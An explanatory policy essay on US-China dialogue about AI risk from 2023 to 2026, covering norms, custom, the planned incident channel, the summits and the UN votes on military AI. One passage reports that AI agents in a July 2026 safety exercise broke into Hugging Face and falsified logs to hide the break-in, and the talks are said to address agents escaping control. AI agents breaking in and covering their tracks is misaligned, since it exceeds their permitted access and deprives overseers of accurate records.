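# US-China Dialogue on AI Risk: Can Mutual Interest Substitute for Established Norms?

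## What norms, custom and binding agreements are

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have discussed its risks since their presidents met in California in November 2023. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a standing dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They remain rivals in AI, and there are no accepted rules on what counts as an incident or what obligations the governments have to each other when one happens. People disagree about whether shared interest can make up for the lack of rules, and their debate is hard to follow without a few terms from international law and diplomacy.

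Both governments published short accounts of what they had agreed. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), states the dialogue's purpose in one line (to exchange views on risks and benefits) and covers the incident channel in one sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) matches it almost word for word, except that it uses "AI" where the American text uses "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident, specifies what one side must tell the other, or sets a time limit for telling it. The American text also does not say which agencies will run the channel, as Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) pointed out. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds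 Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning depends on what counts as an incident, and the specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas of that. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, which covers this case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington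 think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which may well exclude the break-in. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both research accidents and deliberate attacks using AI, so her definition covers crimes in which no system malfunctioned. These are outside experts' expectations, and neither government has adopted any of them.

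The talks appear to cover risks including AI agents that escape control, cyberattacks by non-state groups, and major military operations that an AI system starts without a human decision, judging by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public remarks in Arab 48 and in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments weigh the dangers differently. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* described the American side as concerned with cyber weaknesses and loss of control, and the Chinese side with regime stability and self-reliance in hardware.

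### The argument in four premises

Parts of the following argument appear in legal texts, official statements and policy commentary, but no single author seems to have made it in exactly this form.

1. Governments that deal with one another normally lean on settled practice, so that each knows roughly what the others expect of it.
2. AI is too new for any settled practice to exist.
3. Policy between the two countries on AI has therefore followed mutual interest, which is to say that each acts, or holds back, where it does better by its own lights if both do the same.
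4. The stability of that policy therefore depends on how far interest alone can carry it.

The phrase "settled practice" comes from international law. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, says that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has repeatedly required such a practice before recognising a rule of unwritten law. It also calls unwritten law an important source of international law. This is good authority for the view that settled practice matters, but weaker support for the premise as worded. The premise is a claim about how governments usually behave, which a legal method for identifying rules cannot establish.

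Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary on the channel that the presidents announced in California, comes closest to supporting the premise that AI is too new to have established norms. It argues that the two countries do not agree, with each other or internally, on what problem they are meant to discuss. In many of their exchanges, "AI" has covered everything from self-driving cars to face recognition and chatbots. The commentary urges the two governments to begin building common expectations about acceptable military uses, which suggests that they did not yet have them. But it also says that neither government is starting from zero, citing official reports on AI from 2016 and 2017 and the declaration from a British-hosted summit in 2023. It therefore supports a milder claim, that expectations between the two countries were thin and unfocused, at least when the channel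 began.

Officials' own statements show that policy has followed interest. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, then national security adviser, named AI among the areas "where our interests align". The official account of the same meeting, The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), also says the leaders stressed cooperation on areas of shared interest. But these statements don't show that a lack of norms forced officials to rely on interest, because Sullivan listed AI alongside counternarcotics and climate, two fields in which states have had treaties for decades. American officials evidently talk about interest whether or not there is law on the subject.

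The language also varies. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of the two countries' "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Responsibility" is closer to the language of a norm than to that of a bargain, but leaders can say such things on these occasions without committing to anything, so the phrase is weak evidence of a norm.

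In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but that "our interests will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the worry behind the final premise. If interest alone sustains the policy, the policy is in trouble whenever the two countries' interests diverge. But a government may also keep up a policy because domestic law requires it, or because an office has staff who do the work every day. Anyone who accepts the argument has to show that such supports are absent or too weak to matter.

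### The terms

A **norm** is a shared expectation among states about proper conduct, whether or not it is law. The September 2026 summit produced an example outside AI. Both Tulsa Today's text and the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs record the view that no country may impose tolls on international waterways. Observers can recognise that expectation, and notice when a country defies it, without first settling whether a legal rule supports it.

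**Custom**, short for customary international law, is narrower. It is unwritten law that depends on two elements, according to the conclusions the International Law Commission completed in 2018, which are printed in full in the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019). The first is a general practice, meaning conduct by states that is widespread, representative and consistent. The second is that states accept the practice as law (*opinio juris*), meaning that they follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Each element needs separate evidence. In the Commission's terms, practice without that sense of right or obligation is only a non-binding usage, and a belief about what the law should be, with no practice behind it, is "mere aspiration".

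The immunity of states from each other's courts is a standard example of custom. To establish the practice, the International Court of Justice looked at national court decisions in suits against foreign states, at some countries' statutes, and at governments' claims of immunity. To establish acceptance as law, it relied on the fact that governments claiming immunity asserted a right to it under international law, and governments granting it acknowledged a duty to do so. Diplomatic asylum, the sheltering of a fugitive in an embassy, failed the same test. In the Asylum case, one party claimed that the state granting refuge could classify the fugitive's offence by itself, with binding effect. The Court found the practice so contradictory, and so influenced by political expediency, that it could discern no constant usage that states accepted as law.

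Several of the Commission's conclusions bear on AI. Custom needs no minimum duration, provided that the practice is general, so a technology's newness does not by itself rule custom out. Practice can consist of words as well as deeds, and sometimes of inaction. If states could object to a practice and the circumstances call for an objection, their silence over time can be evidence that they accept the practice as law. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it. Only states and, in certain cases, international organisations can create the practice. If every AI company in the two countries voluntarily reported its accidents, that would not be state practice, but a statute requiring them to report would be.

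A **treaty** is a written agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. The UN Charter, for example, binds both the United States and China. Treaties are the most familiar kind of **binding agreement**, which is any agreement that creates such obligations, whatever its title. A treaty may also record an existing customary rule, help an emerging one become established, or start a practice that states later accept as law.

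A **political commitment** is a promise between governments that they intend to keep but that is not legally binding. In September 2026 the United States and China promised to support each other as hosts of two summits that autumn and winter, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting and the G20. If either had broken this promise, the other could have complained or retaliated in kind, but would have had no legal claim.

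A **confidence-building measure** is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. In November 2025 the American and Chinese defence chiefs, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, agreed that their armed forces should have a channel for preventing and de-escalating conflicts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Defense Secretary*. The term describes a step's purpose, while "treaty" and "political commitment" describe its legal force, so a hotline can be a confidence-building measure whether governments set it up by treaty or by informal agreement. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the AI dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, a label that leaves its legal status open.

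**Track One** refers to talks between governments, and **Track Two** to unofficial talks between experts and former officials, often hosted by a think tank or university. Ideas can move from Track Two to Track One, as happened with the military talks of 2022 and 2023. Formal contacts between the two armed forces broke off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, said in the KPBS story that her side floated ideas in Track Two meetings about the level and topics of resumed talks. Officials then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and the presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the contacts. People speak more freely in Track Two because nobody expects a public consensus at the end, but nothing they agree there commits a government.

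### Starting, sustaining and binding

People who ask whether mutual interest is "enough" for cooperation on AI may be asking any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

Starting cooperation only requires two rivals to agree on something. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The White House announced the channel five days later. This is some evidence that mutual interest can start cooperation, and do so quickly. It is hard to say how strong the evidence is, because AI was one of eight items on Beijing's list, alongside a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion of goods, and each president had reasons unrelated to AI to want a successful summit.

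Mutual interest may not be enough to sustain cooperation, because a government can benefit from having an alert channel and still lose by using it on a particular day. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a system and the damage has not yet reached the United States. An alert would reveal to Washington a weakness in a leading Chinese model, and perhaps what the model can do. Beijing would have to weigh that disclosure against the warnings it hopes to receive in future, which are worth less if it doubts that Washington would send them. According to VOA, Triolo thought a channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Channels can also lapse for reasons unrelated to their subject, as the military channel did over Taiwan.

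An obligation is supposed to hold even when keeping it is inconvenient, so a practice that both sides follow only while it suits them is not yet an obligation, however long it lasts. Treaties are the more direct way to turn shared interest into obligation. Two governments may sign a treaty purely out of interest, but once they have consented, the duty no longer depends on that interest. A state can still break a treaty, and two states can keep up a useful habit for decades with no law behind it, so evidence that cooperation lasts is not evidence that it is legally binding, or vice versa.

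Custom is the slower way to create a binding rule, and mutual interest makes it harder to prove. The International Law Commission notes that practice is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or places a heavy burden on it. If both governments sent alerts for years because doing so served their interests, those alerts would be weak evidence that either felt obliged to send them. An alert that embarrassed the sender would be better evidence, especially if the sender explained that it had a legal duty to give it. Custom between only two states is possible in principle, because the Commission's conclusions allow for custom that applies only among a few states, provided they follow a practice and accept it as law among themselves.

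## The official talks from 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping opened the official talks on AI in November 2023, when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should discuss the technology's risks. Unlike the military contacts they restarted at the same meeting, the AI talks had no history or settled purpose. The presidents did not specify which kinds of AI or which dangers their officials should cover.

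### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The talks were at working level (below the rank of minister), according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one, so diplomats and security officials handled the subject on both sides. Each government then published its own short account of the meeting. In these accounts, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint text and never held a second round.

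Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Biden had about two months left in office. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the pledge in its written readout. The pledge was narrow, but it addressed how AI should be used, whereas Woodside had produced only a decision to talk. No further official talks on AI took place under Biden.

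### What Track Two contributed before Lima

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the nuclear pledge was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level" on the same subject. Reuters described the pledge as following the Geneva talks. The two accounts are compatible, because Geneva was a single meeting on AI risk in general and the experts had been discussing the nuclear question for much longer.

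Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs Track Two talks, said such talks make policy circles more aware of each other's red lines and how the other side makes decisions. This knowledge is probably more useful on nuclear weapons than on most subjects, since neither government can easily ask the other in a formal session how it commands its nuclear forces. An official who already knows that Beijing would accept a sentence about human control can present it to a president with little risk of a refusal.

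Shanahan has a reason to think well of talks he took part in, and he did not say which meeting or draft reached the officials. His account is therefore better evidence that Track Two helped than that the pledge would have failed without it. But it fits what Sarah Beran, who took part for the government, said about how the military contacts resumed.

Track Two also depends on governments wanting to use it. Kennedy said that the talks need some official support on both sides, and that they can "buy time" and prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. The experience of Lima partly supports his view. Experts had helped produce a sentence that both presidents could endorse, but they could not make the next American administration take up the subject.

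### More than two years without an official AI dialogue

The next official dialogue on AI came 28 months after the Geneva meeting. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two countries spent much of that year in a trade war. Little further cooperation on AI followed the nuclear pledge, AFP reported in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The unofficial talks continued. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told KPBS that she had joined several discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, and called them "very substantive". Shanahan noticed that his Chinese counterparts had begun to acknowledge that China was behind in some areas and to say that AI was too important not to discuss. But some participants found the Trump administration less engaged with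 Track Two than its predecessors, so much of this may not have reached American officials.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi put AI back on the official agenda when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The following Tuesday, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to TAG24.

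The two men described different purposes for the talks. Bessent was concerned that criminals or terrorists might get hold of a very capable model. The American company Anthropic had recently withheld its model Mythos from general release because hackers could exploit it. Guo said that the two countries should promote the development and governance of AI together, for the benefit of "the international community". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing expected a wider agenda than in 2024, possibly including the effect of AI on youth employment. He also thought the talks would go better if the governments dealt with chip exports separately.

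Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Preparations were still at an early stage in late July, according to Reuters sources cited by AsiaOne. Four of them said Bessent would lead for the United States, but neither side had settled who else would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One source said the Chinese authorities needed about another month to decide which ministries to send. Reuters sought comment from five Chinese bodies, which gives some idea of how many could claim a role in the talks: the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator, the industry and foreign ministries, and the cabinet. None replied immediately.

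Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One source said China wanted technical discussions, not political ones. In a television interview that week, Bessent said the US government was finding the watermarks of American language models on many Chinese ones, and called this unacceptable. The consultant Paul Triolo expected little from a first meeting beyond agreement on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

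### New York, 20 September 2026

The first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Bessent told reporters on the Sunday that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He compared the mechanism to other cross-border activity and said that the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency".

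The Chinese account was much less detailed. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Bessent and He had discussed issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics. It called the economic and trade discussions "candid, in-depth and constructive". AI was in the headline, at least in the version China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the following Thursday that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. The spokesperson did not mention a notification system.

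It is therefore hard to say exactly what the two sides agreed in New York. On the Sunday, Bessent spoke of an American proposal. Soon afterwards he told CNBC that he had agreed with He to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state actors. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* later described the New York result as an agreement in principle to coordinate. Most likely, He accepted the idea and left the announcement to the presidents, who met four days later. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group was already calling the mechanism an "initial outcome" and a precedent for other countries. That was premature, because only one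 side had described it in public.

Since Geneva, responsibility for the AI talks had moved to the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier, who outranked the officials who met in 2024 and could take a proposal straight to their presidents. But AI was now one item on a trade agenda. In the same round, the two sides discussed tariff reductions, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce in their trade war. Because the trade negotiators meet often, the AI talks can too. But any quarrel that stops the trade negotiations could also stop the AI talks, a risk that was smaller under the Geneva format.

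### Washington, 24 and 25 September 2026

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The White House published its account late the next night as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Foreign Ministry issued its own list. Neither is a joint statement, but their near-identical passages on AI suggest that officials worked on them together. The comparison below draws on two reports, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times.

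| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
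| Word for the technology | Reports that the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" |

The disagreement over the name is mostly about presentation. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so the American title, read literally, suggests a much narrower subject. Even if Xi did agree to the term, his government did not adopt it. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep up exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as the headline of a Xinhua report put it (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

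Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as the first round, although the presidents did not announce the dialogue until five days later. Both texts therefore promised a second round by a certain month, whereas the 2024 talks had never reached a second round.

The Washington meeting was also the first time Beijing confirmed the incident channel in writing. It is fairly clear that between May and September the presidents agreed to talk, the negotiators discussed an American proposal for warnings, and the presidents then approved it in outline. How the channel would operate was left for November.

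### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Seven weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan at a New York dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation that also runs Track Two talks. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. Bessent said that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China at Trump's direction. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he also said that the two governments were still setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident.

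He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. Pre-release testing was not in the September texts, so it was new to the public agenda. It is also closer to the technical discussion that China was said to want in July. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent planned to focus on "superintelligence" in his consultations in Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city where Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders would meet the following week.

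In Phoenix TV's account, Ambassador Xie spoke about the relationship as a whole, calling for the two sides to carry out what their presidents had agreed and to expand cooperation in trade, technology and other fields. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), gave a sharper reply two days later. It supported dialogue to control risks and prevent misuse, but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. An editorial in a state newspaper is not a government position, but it does suggest that Beijing wanted to keep export controls linked to the AI talks, whereas American officials insisted that the controls were not negotiable.

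On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those controls by restricting remote access to advanced chips. Bessent had pressed for the new rule for months, according to the Los Angeles Times, and he secured it hours before he left for Asia with Trump. The official responsible for talking to China about AI risk was also one of the main advocates of limiting China's access to AI hardware. China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries objected to the rule, but the meeting in Shenzhen went ahead.

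### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The talks continued into an unplanned lunch. According to the Chinese readout, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg's story appeared.

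Xi's remarks on AI were brief. He said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against its safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article, which took its account from Xinhua, does not mention the incident channel or a further round of the dialogue.

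The next day, Bessent and Trump gave accounts that did not match. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In Reuters' report of the interview for The Straits Times, he ranked this among the trip's main achievements and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. Trump, speaking to reporters at the White House, did not describe a military pledge. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

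All three statements may come from the same brief exchange. Xi's phrase about human control covers military uses without mentioning them, so Bessent could have been reporting a more specific discussion of the same idea. Trump may have been describing the agreement Bessent described or a plan for something larger, and the public record does not show which. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the military pledge, so it rests on the word of one American official. That makes it less well documented than the 2024 nuclear pledge, which appeared in a White House readout.

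By late November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide, for example, which operations count as major.

Trump's remark about guardrails is interesting mainly because he had argued for months that regulating AI would slow American companies and help China catch up. In the same press conference, he repeated that the United States was ahead and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A president who generally dislikes restraints may still accept some that also bind his rival. But he announced an intention, and did so unilaterally, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a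 result of the talks.

### The meeting with Putin

Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin the same afternoon for the three leaders' first summit, which lasted a little over an hour. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and Trump wanted China to join negotiations on a successor.

During the preparations, officials from the three countries were trying to agree on the role of AI in nuclear command and control, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. A source told the newspaper that the officials were concentrating on subjects where consensus was possible, and specifically named this one. Working groups had also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. An agreement on AI would have brought Russia into something like the understanding that Biden and Xi had reached in Lima.

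The leaders' "Declaration Toward Peace" reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and commits the three countries to dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, attributed the same points to a White House statement. Neither account mentions AI. A clause on AI in nuclear command would have been the newest thing in the document, so reporters would very probably have noticed it. The most likely explanation is that the three governments could not agree on wording in time, or left the subject for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks.

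Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. The mechanism would be separate from the AI incident channel and deal with tensions in general. It was still a proposal when the meeting ended. Analysts quoted in AFP's *Xi-Putin-Trump summit* (2026) called the meeting "light on substance but immensely symbolic".

### The position in December 2026

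The two governments had promised a second round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is uncertain whether they held one. Neither seems to have published an account of it. After New York, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the emergency line. According to the Los Angeles Times, shortly before the summit he still planned to meet He Lifeng there to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency line. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave a different date. Its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that both governments had formally confirmed the next round for 27 November, and that officials were preparing it through the trade consultations, in person and online.

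That report is somewhat credible because its description of the New York round matches what the Chinese Commerce Ministry and Bessent had said. But it cites no document or official for the date, and no other outlet appears to have reported the date or a meeting on that day. So the exchange may have happened in Shenzhen, or on 27 November, or not at all. If it happened in Shenzhen, it was probably a side conversation at a summit, and neither government has indicated that it produced a text. The presidents touched on AI in their own meeting, but a few remarks don't amount to the exchange on risks and benefits that both September texts describe.

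The incident channel is in a similar state. Bessent described it on 10 November as something the two governments were setting up, and it was still an item for discussion a week later. Neither government seems to have since announced that the channel is open, named the office at either end or reported a test. It could exist anyway, since governments do not always publicise such arrangements. But both had been keen to publicise this one in September, and a working line would have been an easy success for either president to claim in Shenzhen.

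The written results of the 2026 talks were two parallel texts in September and a Chinese readout in November with a few lines on AI. The three-way declaration added a commitment to talk about nuclear risks. This is progress over 2024 in some respects. The officials in charge are more senior, the dialogue has a name, and both governments have put the idea of a warning channel in writing. The presidents also discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

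## How far AI lacks settled custom

Before Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel, governments had spent several years drafting principles for AI, often with both of them taking part. The premise that AI is too new for settled practice is fairly accurate for the subjects the two governments now want to discuss, such as testing models and reporting incidents. It is much less accurate for warfare, where existing law applies to new weapons. Newness also doesn't explain the gaps well, because the two governments had several chances to endorse the same text and one or both of them declined.

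### Declarations and summits

The two governments came closest to a shared norm at the UN General Assembly in 2024. On 21 March the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that China co-sponsored it. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, again without a vote and with American support. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), 140 countries backed it.

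Each government had therefore supported the other's resolution within four months. But both resolutions are recommendations that leave out military uses, and their principles are so broad that neither government had to change anything to comply. They are reasonable evidence of a loose norm that AI should be safe and that poorer countries should share in it, but they do little to show that either government thinks it has a legal duty.

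Domestic policy in the two countries also overlapped at the time. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from both countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They excluded international declarations, so the overlap is in what each country told its own public and is harder to dismiss as diplomatic politeness. But they finished the analysis in mid-2024, and the American side relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Two countries can also worry about the same risk without expecting anything of each other. Sun and Liu (2024), in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, found agreement on reliability, privacy and transparency, but advised the two governments to start by discussing terminology, which suggests they thought the agreement was thin.

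Agreement on military AI faded over three summits. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a call for responsible use, including the United States and China. About as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not, perhaps because of the extra detail. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. The United States, which by then had a president who disliked such agreements, did not endorse it, and neither did China.

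The United States had also drafted its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version in November 2023. Under the declaration, states should keep military AI within international law, with accountability and human oversight. China was not among the 55 endorsers that Camp and Bachman (2025) counted in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Joining was always going to be awkward for Beijing, because the United States had drafted the declaration and was promoting it to its allies.

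The general AI safety summits followed a similar course. Both countries signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. China did not join the governments' statement at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 (a separate event from the military summit in the same city), although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledge there. The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could paralyse AI development, and Camp and Bachman took his remarks as a sign that the administration might move away from multilateral governance altogether.

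The table gives UN votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Text | Date | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action on military AI | February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on military AI | November 2023 | 55 states by April 2025 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI | 21 March 2024 | No vote | Led | Co-sponsored |
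| UN resolution on AI capacity | 1 July 2024 | No vote | Supported | Led |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Refused | Signed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
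| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
| A Coruña text on military AI | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 29 October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |

### UN votes on weapons and nuclear command

The three votes of 1 December 2025 are taken from the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. For the vote on military AI in general, the record does not list China among the opponents or abstainers, so China either voted in favour or did not vote.

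The American vote on that resolution was a reversal, since the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. In 2025 its delegation objected that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution's modest operative part set up a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, where states would discuss, among other things, "existing and emerging normative proposals", as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Americans evidently objected to where such a discussion might lead.

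A US vote against a UN resolution does not reliably show what Washington thinks of the principle in it. In the same committee session, the United States was the only country to oppose a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, it explained that several paragraphs were inconsistent with its policy or under review. Some of its opposition on AI probably had little to do with AI, since the administration was voting against many measures at the UN that autumn.

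Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, has been high and steady. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, and the later totals are 164 and 163. But the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the other opponents in October 2026 as Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. That vote was probably at the committee stage, since the full Assembly usually takes up these texts in December.

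China's position has been less clear. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called a calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Beijing risks very little by taking this position while Washington and Moscow are blocking the instrument.

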